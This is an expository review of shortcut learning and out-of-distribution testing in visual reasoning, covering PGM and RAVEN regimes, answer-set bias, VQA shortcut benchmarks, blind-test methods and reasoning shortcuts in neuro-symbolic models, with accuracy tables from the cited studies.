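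Averages over related regimes are more informative than the published overall average. DRNet has the best overall average, but a different model leads in each of the three groups of regimes. On the three regimes with new combinations, PoNG has the best average (78.6%, against 73.5% for DRNet). On the two with new values of colour and size, Slot-Abstractor leads (65.5%, against 53.0% for DRNet). It solves interpolation puzzles as accurately as neutral ones and has the best extrapolation score of all seven models, despite a lower ID score than DRNet or PoNG. On the two with a held-out attribute, MRNet leads (23.5%, against 20.5% for DRNet), although it has the lowest overall average.

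Only nine of the 32 methods in the 2022 survey had scores in every regime, so an average across all regimes can't be calculated for the other 23. One of those 23, MLRN, scored 98.0% on the neutral puzzles and 14.9% on extrapolation.

### The effect of rule labels

Models in such a table may also differ in the labels used to train them. PGM stores each puzzle's triples, so a developer can train a network to predict the rules as well as the answer. Barrett and colleagues found that this raised WReN's score on held-out attribute pairs from 27.2% to 51.7%. The gap still widened slightly, from 19.5 to 21.7 points, because the validation score rose even more.

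*Johnny* (2025) reports a larger effect for a transformer-based network. Training with rule labels raised its score from 45.1% to 98.0% on held-out triple pairs and from 29.3% to 98.0% on held-out attribute pairs. On held-out triples the score rose only from 23.1% to 28.5%, and on extrapolation it fell from 18.7% to 13.0%. The labels seem to help a network separate and recombine familiar rules, but they don't help much when it has never seen a rule applied to a particular attribute. PoNG's training also includes rule labels, so its 97.7% on triple pairs may be due as much to them as to the network's design.

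The hardest regimes still seem hard for networks of this type. Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci (2026), in *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, describe the drop to near-chance accuracy on extrapolation and held-out attributes as a central problem. They base this on earlier results and tested their own network on other tasks. All of these networks are small and specialised (PoNG has 3.1 million parameters), so their scores are weak evidence of what large general-purpose models can do.

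### Biased answers in RAVEN

RAVEN, from 2019, is the other widely used puzzle set. It has 42,000 training puzzles in seven layouts, such as a single central shape or a grid of shapes, and averages 6.29 rules per puzzle. Its developers generated the wrong answers in a way that gave away the right one.

Suppose the right answer is a large grey pentagon, and each of the seven wrong answers changes one property of it. Three change the colour, two the size and two the shape. Then five of the eight answers are grey, six are large and six are pentagons. Anyone who picks the most common value of each property finds the large grey pentagon without looking at the puzzle.

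Networks learned to pick the correct answer without seeing the puzzle. According to Małkiński and Mańdziuk's survey, a version of CoPINet that saw only the eight answer choices scored 94.2% on RAVEN, while the ordinary version, which also saw the puzzle, scored 91.4%. The ordinary version had looked superhuman because people scored 84.4%.

An ID test could not have exposed this shortcut, because the same program generated the answers for the training and test puzzles. Most of the OOD splits described so far would have missed it as well. If a designer had removed a rule from RAVEN's training puzzles but kept the answer generator, picking the most common properties would have worked just as well on the removed rule, and the result would have looked like excellent generalisation. To expose the shortcut, someone had to change how the answers were generated or hide the puzzle from the model.

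The repaired version, I-RAVEN, builds its answers with a procedure called an attribute bisection tree. For example, it might start with the right answer and add a copy in another colour, then copy both in another size, then copy all four with another shape. Each colour, size and shape then occurs in exactly four of the eight answers, so a network can't find the right answer by looking for the most common properties. The answers-only CoPINet scored 14.2% on I-RAVEN, close to chance, while the full CoPINet scored 46.1%. A different repair, RAVEN-FAIR, was less thorough, since an answers-only network still scored 17.2% on it. PGM also has some of this bias, since a network of the same type scored 22.4% on its neutral puzzles.

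*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) still uses the original RAVEN, testing large language models on 140 of its puzzles with their eight answer choices. A model that has not trained on thousands of RAVEN puzzles has had less chance to learn the shortcut, but it could still choose the correct answer because it resembles all the others. Using I-RAVEN instead would have ruled this out without extra work.

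### A-I-RAVEN's ten regimes

Małkiński and Mańdziuk built A-I-RAVEN to give I-RAVEN regimes like PGM's. Its rules apply directly to attributes, so a (rule, attribute) pair replaces PGM's triple. The four rules are constant, progression, arithmetic and "distribute three", in which the same three values appear in every row. In each regime, certain attributes follow different rules in the test than in training and validation. Four regimes change the rules for a single attribute (colour, position, size or type), and three change them for a pair. The last three concern colour and one named rule.

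In the A/ColorSize regime, colour and size always follow the constant rule during training, so a row might show a small black triangle, a small black square and a small black pentagon. In the test, colour and size follow any rule except constant, so the shapes in a row might become lighter and larger from left to right. A model that has learned to copy the colour and size of the neighbouring panel gets every training and validation puzzle right, but the test is designed to make it fail.

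PoNG's scores, each a mean over three training seeds, fall as the regimes hold out more:

| Test set | PoNG's accuracy |
|---|---|
| I-RAVEN (ID) | 95.9% |
| A/Color, A/Position, A/Size, A/Type | 80.3%, 79.3%, 73.5%, 59.4% |
| A/ColorSize, A/ColorType, A/SizeType | 44.7%, 34.3%, 32.1% |
| Colour with progression, arithmetic, distribute three | 81.4%, 70.0%, 81.3% |

These scores look much better than those on PGM's held-out attributes, but 12.5% is too low a baseline for them. In an A/ColorSize puzzle whose answers come in two colours, two sizes and two shapes, a model that works out the shape and guesses the rest has four answers left and scores 25%. In A/Color, where only the colour is unfamiliar, a model can work out both shape and size, which leaves two answers and a score of 50%. RAVEN-style puzzles have several rules each, so a model can often use the familiar ones to rule out some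 answers, which it usually can't do on PGM.

The errors Małkiński and Mańdziuk examined are consistent with this. They removed a step from PoNG that discards the absolute size of its internal values and keeps only the relations between them. Accuracy fell from 80.3% to 75.4% on A/Color and from 73.5% to 66.6% on A/Size. In the examples they show, the network without this step chose an answer that was correct in every attribute except the held-out one.

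### Removing a whole rule

Every PGM regime keeps all five relations somewhere in training. *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Li, 2025) removes whole rules from I-RAVEN's training puzzles. The first version omits progression for every attribute, and the second omits both progression and arithmetic. Li trained CoPINet and DCNet, which take the images as input, and a transformer, which takes each panel as a list of numbers for attributes such as shape, size and colour. Li tested each model on puzzles with the rules it had seen and on puzzles with only the omitted rules.

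| Model | One rule removed: seen / omitted | Gap (points) | Two rules removed: seen / omitted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (text) | 92.6% / 47.0% | 45.6 | 93.4% / 31.5% | 62.0 |
| CoPINet | 58.5% / 30.3% | 28.2 | 72.8% / 16.1% | 56.6 |
| DCNet | 56.9% / 36.4% | 20.5 | 77.4% / 23.9% | 53.5 |

Removing a second rule from training widens the gaps, but for the image models, worse generalisation accounts for only part of the increase. DCNet's gap grows by 33 points, of which 20.5 come from a higher score on the seen rules. Li attributes this higher score to the remaining puzzles being simpler and therefore easier to learn.

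Difficulty may also account for some of the gap, because the seen rules include the constant rule, which is presumably easier than progression or arithmetic. Li's tables don't include a model trained on all four rules and tested on the same omitted-rule puzzles, which would show how much difficulty contributes.

The transformer's results also depend on whether Li scores individual numbers or whole answers. On puzzles with a single central shape, the model trained without one rule predicted 96.9% of the individual numbers correctly when tested on that rule, but chose the right answer only 45.3% of the time. Wrong answers often differ from the right one in just one or two numbers, which were the ones the missing rule governed.

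### One trained model on several tasks

In all the comparisons so far, the network was retrained for each regime. Shi, Li and Xue (2025), in *Beyond Task-Specific Reasoning*, trained a single network once, on RAVEN and the neutral PGM puzzles, and then tested it on other types of puzzle. Their network rates each candidate answer by how well the other panels predict it, so it can't compare the answers with one another and can't use RAVEN's shortcut.

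The network scored 64.6% on new RAVEN puzzles. On analogies with a two-by-three grid, which it had never seen, it scored 35.8% when the shapes and rules came from RAVEN and 28.8% when they were unfamiliar. The first set has eight answers per puzzle and the second has four, so the scores corrected for chance are 0.27 and 0.05. When the network had to sort an image into one of two groups, where chance is 50%, it scored 84.6% on RAVEN's shapes and rules and 52.8% on unfamiliar ones. It could therefore apply familiar rules to a new type of puzzle to some extent, but it did barely better than chance when the shapes and rules were new as well.

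*I-RAVEN-X* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) introduced a text-only test for language models that resembles PGM's extrapolation regime. It lengthened the rows from three panels to ten and widened the range of each attribute from 10 values to as many as 1,000. Only the developers know what the models were trained on, so we can only presume that the harder puzzles are OOD. The accuracy of GPT-4, a 2023 model, fell from 93.2% to 76.6% on whole puzzles, which seems a moderate loss, and from 73.6% to 8.4% on attributes that followed an arithmetic rule. OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, solved only slightly more of the harder puzzles (80.6%) but got 60.1% of their arithmetic attributes right.

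## Working out which shortcut a gap comes from

A gap between the ID and OOD scores shows that something the model depends on changed between the two splits. Researchers often go further and conclude that the model learned a particular shortcut. A little algebra shows when that conclusion is safe. Suppose a network uses a shortcut on a share $u$ of the items in both splits and the intended rule on the rest. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the shortcut and $r$ the accuracy with which the network applies the intended rule. Then

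$$G=u\,(a_{\text{ID}}-a_{\text{OOD}})+(1-u)\,(r_{\text{ID}}-r_{\text{OOD}}).$$

A gap of 10 points could mean that the network uses a shortcut on 20% of the items and that the shortcut's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. It could also mean that the network uses no shortcut, but the OOD images are harder to make out, so its accuracy with the intended rule falls from 95% to 85%. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the two scores alone. A network can also rely entirely on a shortcut and have no gap if the shortcut works equally well in both splits, as RAVEN's answer bias did.

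Separating these causes takes extra test sets, extra training runs or a version of the test without the image.

### Crossing training sets with test sets

In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained networks to judge whether two objects in an image were the same. They made four sets of images, showing random closed curves ("squiggles"), handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, and photographs of objects. Each training set had 6,400 images, and the test objects never appeared in training. Their best network was a vision transformer, which can compare any two patches of an image directly, and it had been pretrained to match images with captions using CLIP, a method from 2021. They fine-tuned it separately on each set and tested each resulting model on all four. The scores are medians over five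 training seeds.

| Fine-tuned on | Squiggles | Characters | Shapes | Photographs | OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.8% |
| Characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% | 68.5% |
| Photographs | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% | 72.6% |

The ID scores, on the diagonal, are all between 99% and 100%, so an ID test could not have distinguished the four models. The diagonal also controls for difficulty. Models trained on other images average only 51.8% on squiggles, but the network can learn to compare squiggles, since it scores 99.6% after training on them.

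Models trained on shapes do well on photographs, and vice versa, but both do badly on squiggles and characters, which lack the colour and texture of the other two. This is the pattern one would expect if the models had learned to compare colour or texture instead of shape.

Some of the drop, however, comes from a misplaced cut-off. The network gives each image a score for "same" and answers "same" if the score is above a cut-off. If unfamiliar images push all the scores up or down, the cut-off ends up in the wrong place. A measure called AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off. It is the probability that a random "same" image gets a higher score than a random "different" one, so 0.5 is chance. On characters, the model trained on shapes has an accuracy of 55.4% but an AUC of 0.91, so it can tell most of the pairs apart and much of its gap comes from the cut-off. On squiggles its AUC is only 0.62,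 so it is much worse at telling those pairs apart.

To find out which property the networks compare, Tartaglini and colleagues first removed colour and texture from the shapes. A vision transformer trained from scratch on coloured shapes scored 92.9% on new coloured shapes, 66.2% on greyscale ones and 62.6% on plain grey silhouettes. The low score on silhouettes is weak evidence of a colour shortcut, because the same network could hardly learn to compare silhouettes even when trained on them, scoring only 53.5% on new ones.

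A second experiment gave clearer results. In the original shapes set, two objects either match in colour, texture and shape or differ in all three. Tartaglini and colleagues made test sets for all eight combinations of matching and differing properties and recorded how often each model classified the objects as "same".

| What the two objects share | From scratch, coloured shapes | CLIP, coloured shapes | CLIP, silhouettes |
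|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Shape | 15% | 1% | 4% |
| Texture | 17% | 3% | 0% |
| Colour | 86% | 12% | 0% |
| Texture and shape | 16% | 9% | 24% |
| Colour and shape | 87% | 41% | 47% |
| Colour and texture | 96% | 89% | 2% |
| All three | 97% | 100% | 100% |

The model trained from scratch answers "same" when the colours match and pays little attention to anything else. The CLIP model trained on coloured shapes is more surprising. It scored 98.2% on silhouettes, so it had almost no gap when colour and texture were missing. But when two objects had the same colour and texture and different shapes, it called them the same 89% of the time. It can compare shapes when it has to, but gives them less weight when other properties are available. A test that only removes a cue would have missed this preference. (Whether the preference is an error is debatable, because the training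 images contained no partial matches.)

Another possible shortcut was to compare a few pixels, since "same" objects in training were identical pixel by pixel. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore rendered 1,024 realistic images of three-dimensional objects on a table, each object rotated at random. The CLIP transformers scored 80% to 90% on these images without further training, which they could not have done by matching pixels.

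The squiggle-trained model, the best of the four, answered "same" to every image in an older test set called Lines, where the two "different" objects are mirror images of each other. When Tartaglini and colleagues built mirror-image pairs from their own objects, the model's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 77.1% on squiggles and from 97.7% to 51.6% on characters. It had evidently learned to treat mirror images as the same, perhaps because developers often flip images during pretraining. The researchers suspect a failure of perception on a set of arrows, because some symbols overlap or lie closer together than any in training.

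### Separating recognition from reasoning

A model may fail on a scene with a new combination of properties because it doesn't recognise the new object, or because it recognises the object but can't reason about it. Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA*, separated these possibilities with a two-by-two design. Their dataset, CLEVR-HOPE, has 29 parts. In each, they removed one pair of properties, such as "rubber cylinder", from both the images and the questions used for training. (In the original *CLEVR* palette test, held-out combinations could still occur in the training questions.)

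Each part has four test sets. The complex sets contain ordinary *CLEVR* scenes and questions, and the minimal sets show a single object and ask only whether, for example, any rubber cylinders are visible. Both kinds come in an ID version with familiar pairs and an OOD version with the held-out pair. If the minimal gap measures the loss in recognition and the complex gap measures the loss in recognition and reasoning together, then

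$$G_{\text{reasoning}}=G_{\text{complex}}-G_{\text{minimal}}.$$

These are the results for rubber cylinders from LXMERT, trained from scratch on 560,000 questions and averaged over three runs:

| | Familiar pairs (ID) | Rubber cylinders (OOD) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 99.9% | 80.4% | 19.5 |
| Complex | 96.2% | 85.1% | 11.1 |

The subtraction gives −8.4 points, so there is no sign of an extra loss in reasoning. The result is negative probably because a model can answer many complex questions without recognising the full pair. If a scene has only one cylinder, for instance, a model can find "the rubber cylinder" by shape alone. The two kinds of question therefore don't depend equally on the new pair, so the subtraction is only a rough estimate.

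LXMERT's score of 80.4% is also only 5.4 points higher than a model would get by always answering "no". For each image of a rubber cylinder, the minimal OOD set has three matching images in which the material, the shape or both are different, so "no" is the right answer 75% of the time. Corrected for that baseline, LXMERT's score is 0.22. If it made no mistakes on the images without a rubber cylinder, it would be recognising 22% of the rubber cylinders.

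Averages over all 29 held-out pairs are more reliable. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues grouped the pairs by the number of possible combinations of the two properties. For example, two sizes and two materials make four combinations.

| Possible combinations | Example of a held-out pair | Minimal gap (points) | Complex gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Large rubber object | 14.2 | 13.8 |
| 6 | Rubber cylinder | 11.0 | 9.3 |
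| 16 | Cyan rubber object | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 24 | Cyan cylinder | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The minimal and complex gaps differ by less than two points in every row, so almost all of the loss is already present when the model only has to recognise one object.

The table also suggests what goes wrong in training. When large rubber objects are removed, every large object in the training images is metal and every rubber object is small, so a model can treat size and material as a single property and rarely be wrong. When cyan rubber objects are removed, every cyan object is metal, but the other seven colours still come in both materials, so the model has plenty of evidence that colour and material vary independently. More data of the same kind did not narrow the gap. For the pairs with four combinations, the complex gap was 12.0 points with 200,000 training questions and 13.8 with 560,000.

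The pairs with many combinations all involve colour, which might be easier to recombine. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues checked this by holding out only pairs of colour and shape and varying the number of other combinations in the training set from 4 to 24. Fewer combinations again produced larger gaps, so colour itself is not the explanation.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues leave tests of models stronger than LXMERT to later work. But new pairings still cause problems for some recent systems, such as the robot models tested in 2026 on instructions about upside-down cups.

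### One OOD set for each suspected shortcut

Photographs contain many accidental regularities, and a single OOD set usually breaks only one of them. In *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) built nine OOD sets for one training set. Their benchmark, VQA-VS, reorganises a large collection of questions about photographs into 461,124 for training, 32,723 for validation and 164,264 for ID testing.

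Three of the suspected shortcuts depend on a single cue. A model might answer "tennis" whenever a question begins with "what sport" (the question type), "green" whenever the question contains the word "grass" (a keyword), or "green" whenever the picture shows grass (a key object). The other six combine these cues, such as two keywords or a question type with an object.

To choose the keyword of a question, Si and colleagues calculated how strongly each word $w$ is associated with the answer $a$:

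$$MI(w,a)=\log\frac{f(w,a)}{f(w)\,f(a)/K}.$$

Here $f$ is the number of questions in which something occurs, and $K$ is the total number of questions. Suppose that, of 1,000 questions, 20 mention a banana and 50 have the answer "yellow". If the two were unrelated, they would occur together in about one question. If they occur together in 15, the value is log 15, and "banana" will probably be the keyword.

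Si and colleagues then grouped the ID test questions by each cue and selected the rare answers in the unbalanced groups, using the same limits as GQA-OOD. The table shows results for UpDn (another name for BUTD), UpDn trained with LMH, and LXMERT. LMH is a 2019 training method meant to stop a network from relying on the question type.

| Test set | UpDn | UpDn with LMH | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|
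| ID | 65.2% | 56.9% | 72.2% |
| Question type | 32.4% | 33.4% | 36.5% |
| Key object | 33.4% | 33.7% | 37.7% |
| Two key objects | 41.3% | 41.4% | 46.4% |
| Keyword | 45.1% | 44.0% | 52.0% |
| Question type and object | 46.5% | 46.2% | 53.5% |
| Keyword and object | 54.3% | 51.1% | 62.5% |
| Question type and keyword | 55.3% | 53.2% | 63.2% |
| Two keywords | 56.1% | 54.8% | 64.2% |
| All three cues | 56.9% | 55.0% | 67.4% |

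LXMERT's gap ranges from 4.8 points on the set for all three cues to 35.7 on the set for question type. The larger gap may not mean that question type is the shortcut it uses most, because rare answers also tend to have few training examples, as on GQA-OOD, and this probably affects some sets more than others. An answer that is rare among all "what color" questions is likely to be rare in the training data as a whole, whereas "red" is rare among questions about bananas but may be common elsewhere.

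The sets also overlap. The key-object set contains 79% of the questions in the question-type set, which could explain why every model scores about the same on both. Si and colleagues acknowledge that they can't completely isolate one shortcut from the others.

The nine sets are more useful for comparing two versions of the same network. On VQA-CP v2, an older benchmark that shifts only the answers to each question type, LMH raised UpDn's score from 41.6% to 52.0%. On VQA-VS, it raised the score on the question-type set by 0.9 points and lowered it on six of the other sets. Its gap on the question-type set did shrink, from 32.8 to 23.5 points, but 8.3 of those 9.2 points came from a lower ID score. There is little sign here that LMH made the network better at using the image. (All three models date from 2019 or earlier.)

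### Hiding the image

A researcher can use a blind test, in which the model answers without seeing the image, to find a shortcut that works in both splits but depends only on the question or the answer choices. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual blind test measures what a model can already answer without the image, but not what it could learn to answer from the benchmark's own patterns.

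Their method divides the test questions into five parts. A text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, trains on the questions and answers in four parts and answers the questions in the fifth. Over five rounds, it answers every question without having trained on that question. The gain over its score before training estimates how much it can learn from the text alone. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability the model gives to the correct option. For numerical questions, it measures how close the model's answer is to the correct one.

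| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench has 5,130 questions about videos of rooms, such as how many chairs there are or how large an object is. The answer to more than half of its counting questions is "2". Some kinds of object, such as dishwashers, vary so little in size that a model can estimate their size from the name. In CV-Bench, 64 questions ask whether books or another object is closer to the camera, and the answer is books in 60 of them.

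An ordinary blind test would have missed much of this. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, about the same as on MMStar, but training raised its score by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and only 5.4 on MMStar. By contrast, Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from the text of MMMU, a collection of college-level questions, but GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images. GPT-4o was probably using knowledge from its pretraining, which is a different shortcut and needs a different remedy.

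Brown and colleagues also fine-tuned a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 questions made from other scenes with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score with video rose from 36.7 to 57.1, and its score without video rose from 25.9 to 44.7. Because the model improved nearly as much without video, the gain with video doesn't show that it became much better at spatial reasoning. The results also don't prove that the model ignored the video when it had it, since it could have learned to answer the same questions both with and without the video.

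To reduce the problem, Brown and colleagues filtered out 54% of the questions, mainly those with predictable answers. On the remaining questions, the fine-tuned model scored 48.7 with video and 32.0 without. The difference grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. The difference also grew for newer models, from 19.2 to 26.0 points for Cambrian-S, a model specialised in spatial questions, and from 11.1 to 13.2 for InternVL3-9B. Some of these changes may come from the different mix of questions, because the filtering removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction and only 2% of the easy ones.

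A low blind score doesn't rule out shortcuts. A stronger text model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed, and no blind test can detect a shortcut that depends on the image. In the toy example of coloured shapes, colour is visible only in the picture, so a blind model would score at chance even though a model that sees the image could rely entirely on colour.

### Whether ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy

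If models with higher ID scores always had higher OOD scores, developers could improve both by working on the first, and shortcuts would matter less. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found strong evidence for such a relationship in image classification and in a task of estimating an object's position. They trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. On many pairs of datasets, the points lay close to a line of the form

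$$\Phi^{-1}(S_{\text{OOD}})\approx\alpha\,\Phi^{-1}(S_{\text{ID}})+\beta,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function and stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For 1,060 models trained on the image collection CIFAR-10 and tested on a newer version of it, the line explained 99.7% of the variance. Changing a network's size, its training time or the amount of data moved it along the line but not off it.

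When models fall on such a line, a smaller gap may mean only that a model is more accurate in general. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=-0.5$, a model with 90% ID accuracy has about 78% OOD accuracy, and one with 97.5% has about 93%. The gap shrinks from 12 points to 5 even though both models are on the same line.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, including Camelyon17, in which a model looks for tumours in tissue images from several hospitals and the OOD images come from a new hospital. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

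Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, examined this exception more closely. They took ten pretrained networks and retrained the last layer of each, using ten seeds and one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. The differences in ID accuracy were small, but the pattern became clearer when they trained sets of classifiers to rely on different features. They also found inverse relationships, to varying extents, on four of five other datasets.

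Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed inverse patterns between ID and OOD scores because of the models they compared. When the team plotted only the versions trained for ten passes and combined all ten networks, the inverse pattern disappeared and the points formed a vertical line. A developer who always chooses the model with the best ID score may therefore discard the one with the best OOD score.

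The two findings are compatible. In the toy example with swapped colours, let a network use colour on a share $u$ of the pictures and read the shape correctly with probability $r$ on the rest. Colour is always right in the ID test and always wrong in the OOD test, so

$$S_{\text{ID}}=u+(1-u)r,\qquad S_{\text{OOD}}=(1-u)r.$$

If $u$ stays at 0.2 and $r$ improves from 0.5 to 0.9, the ID score rises from 60% to 92% and the OOD score from 40% to 72%. If $r$ stays at 0.9 and $u$ rises from 0 to 0.5, the ID score rises from 90% to 95% but the OOD score falls from 90% to 45%. ID and OOD scores are therefore positively correlated when models differ mainly in skill, and negatively correlated when they differ mainly in how much they use the shortcut.

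Results from visual reasoning fit this explanation. Four networks on VQA-VS with no special training against shortcuts have ID scores of 62.0%, 65.2%, 66.3% and 72.2%, and their average OOD scores rise in the same order, from 42.7% to 53.7%. UpDn with LMH is an exception to this trend, because its ID score of 56.9% is the lowest of the five but its OOD average of 45.9% is higher than the weakest ordinary network's. On the same-different task, the four CLIP transformers have almost identical ID scores, but their OOD averages span 29 points. They were trained on different images, which affected what they compared much more than how well they did on familiar objects.

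Later work has identified conditions in which the positive relationship does not hold. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that errors in the training data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can make the relationship negative. They also prove a lower bound on the OOD error of a linear classifier under these conditions. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares algorithms that predict a model's OOD performance. The algorithms fail on datasets where an irrelevant attribute is strongly correlated with the category. On PACS, an image dataset without such strong correlations, five of them ranked performance fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79 for the different categories. The predictions are therefore least reliable on datasets with strong shortcuts, where a direct OOD test is most needed.

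## Right answers from wrong concepts

The shortcuts described so far replace the intended rule with an easier one. A model can also apply the intended rule exactly and still be wrong about what the image shows. This can happen in two-stage neuro-symbolic models, which combine neural networks with symbolic logic. A neural network first extracts concepts from the image, such as "there is a red light", and a second stage derives the label from those concepts using rules that the developers wrote.

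*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The training data usually pair dashcam images with only the correct action, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. If the network learns to report a red light whenever the image contains either a red light or a pedestrian, the car will still stop whenever it should, but the reason given will be wrong when there is only a pedestrian.

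This is a reasoning shortcut. An ID test that scores only the labels can't detect it, since the labels are right.

### Why the labels don't settle the concepts

Let $x$ be an image, $c$ a combination of concepts and $\beta(c)$ the label that the rules assign to it. If the network gives each combination the probability $p_\theta(c\mid x)$, the probability of a label $y$ is

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{c:\,\beta(c)=y}p_\theta(c\mid x).$$

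Training makes the correct labels as probable as possible. A label's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the concept combinations that produce it, so it stays the same if the network moves probability from the correct combination to a wrong one with the same label. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image of two handwritten digits, labeled with their sum. If the sum is 10, nine combinations fit, from (1, 9) to (9, 1), and the label does not distinguish between them.

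Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, define a reasoning shortcut by two conditions:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\max_{\theta'}\mathcal L(\theta')\quad\text{and}\quad p_\theta(C\mid X)\neq p^*(G\mid X).$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the average log-probability of the correct training labels, $C$ stands for the predicted concepts, $G$ for the true ones and $p^*$ for their true distribution. The first condition means that no setting of the network's parameters would fit the training labels better. A model that misreads digits and gets the sums wrong fails this condition, so it is a poor model rather than one with a reasoning shortcut. Training a model with a reasoning shortcut for longer won't help, because it already has the best possible training score.

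A network normally has to read a digit the same way in every pair, which rules out many wrong readings. How many remain depends on which sums appear in training. Take the digits 0 to 4 and four training sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Let $r(d)$ be the digit that the network reports when it sees $d$. The first two sums require $r(0)=0$ and $r(1)=1$. The other two require only

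$$r(3)=5-r(2),\qquad r(4)=6-r(2).$$

Every reading must lie between 0 and 4, so $r(2)$ can be 2, 3 or 4. These digits form eleven other pairs, which can serve as an OOD test.

| Reading of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Training sums correct | Other sums correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 of 4 | 11 of 11 |
| 0, 1, 3, 2, 3 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 11 |
| 0, 1, 4, 1, 2 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 11 |

Both shortcuts give the right answer for 1 + 1 and fail on every other unseen pair. For 3 + 4, one gives 5 and the other gives 3. The generalisation gap is 91 points, even though the OOD test contains no new digits or rules.

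More images of the same four sums would not rule out the two shortcuts, because both fit those sums perfectly. Adding just one new sum, 2 + 2 = 4, to the training set would leave only the correct reading, because $r(2)$ would then have to be 2.

### Counting shortcuts before training

The calculation above used the rules and the list of training sums, but no trained network. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, built a tool that does the same kind of count for other tasks. It is part of *rsbench*, their collection of tasks prone to reasoning shortcuts. (The three readings in the table are the ones *rsbench* lists for its task MNAdd-Half.) The tool takes the rules as a logical formula, together with the concept combinations in the training data, and produces a second formula whose solutions are the readings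 that fit. An ordinary logic solver can then count the solutions, or estimate their number if there are too many to count.

A small example shows how the rules affect the count. Each image contains three handwritten bits, each 0 or 1, and the label is either their AND (true if all three are 1) or their XOR (true if an odd number of them are 1). Suppose each bit the network reports always matches one of the three true bits or is always the opposite of one. Each reported bit then has six possibilities, so there are $6^3=216$ readings in all.

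If training includes all eight combinations of the three bits, six readings fit AND, because the network can report the bits in any order but can't flip any of them. For XOR, 24 readings fit, because flipping two bits leaves the answer unchanged. There are four ways to flip none or two of the three bits, and each works with all six orders. Only one of the readings is correct for each function.

More readings fit when there is less training data. If the only training example is (1, 1, 1), the same calculation gives 27 readings for AND and 108 for XOR.

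The network's design also matters. A network that processes each bit's image separately can't confuse their order, which leaves one reading for AND and four for XOR. If it also uses the same weights for all three images, it must flip all the bits or none. Flipping all three would change the XOR, so only the correct reading remains. According to Marconato and colleagues, four factors determine whether shortcuts exist: the rules, the coverage of the training set, the functions the network can learn and the loss function.

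Counting a task's shortcuts can prove that it has none of the kind considered. If it has some, the count doesn't give the probability that training will end in one of them. A task with a single shortcut could be worse than one with 50 if that shortcut is easier for networks to learn than the correct reading.

### Tasks and scores in *rsbench*

*rsbench* contains tasks in arithmetic, logic and driving. Some are generators with which researchers make their own data, and others come with fixed splits:

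| Task | What the model must decide | Training | Validation | ID test | OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNAdd-Half | Sum of two digits from 0 to 4 | 2,940 | 840 | 420 | 1,080 |
| MNAdd-EvenOdd | Sum of two digits, both even or both odd in training | 6,720 | 1,920 | 960 | 5,040 |
| Kand-Logic | Whether sets of coloured shapes fit a pattern | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | None |
| BDD-OIA | Safe actions in real dashcam images | 16,082 | 2,270 | 4,572 | None |
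| SDD-OIA | Safe actions in computer-rendered traffic scenes | 6,820 | 1,464 | 1,464 | 1,000 |

One of the generators, CLE4EVR, produces scenes like those in *CLEVR*. By default, a scene is positive if at least two objects have the same shape and colour. A network that consistently swaps the names of two colours gets every label right, since two objects that match in colour still match after the swap.

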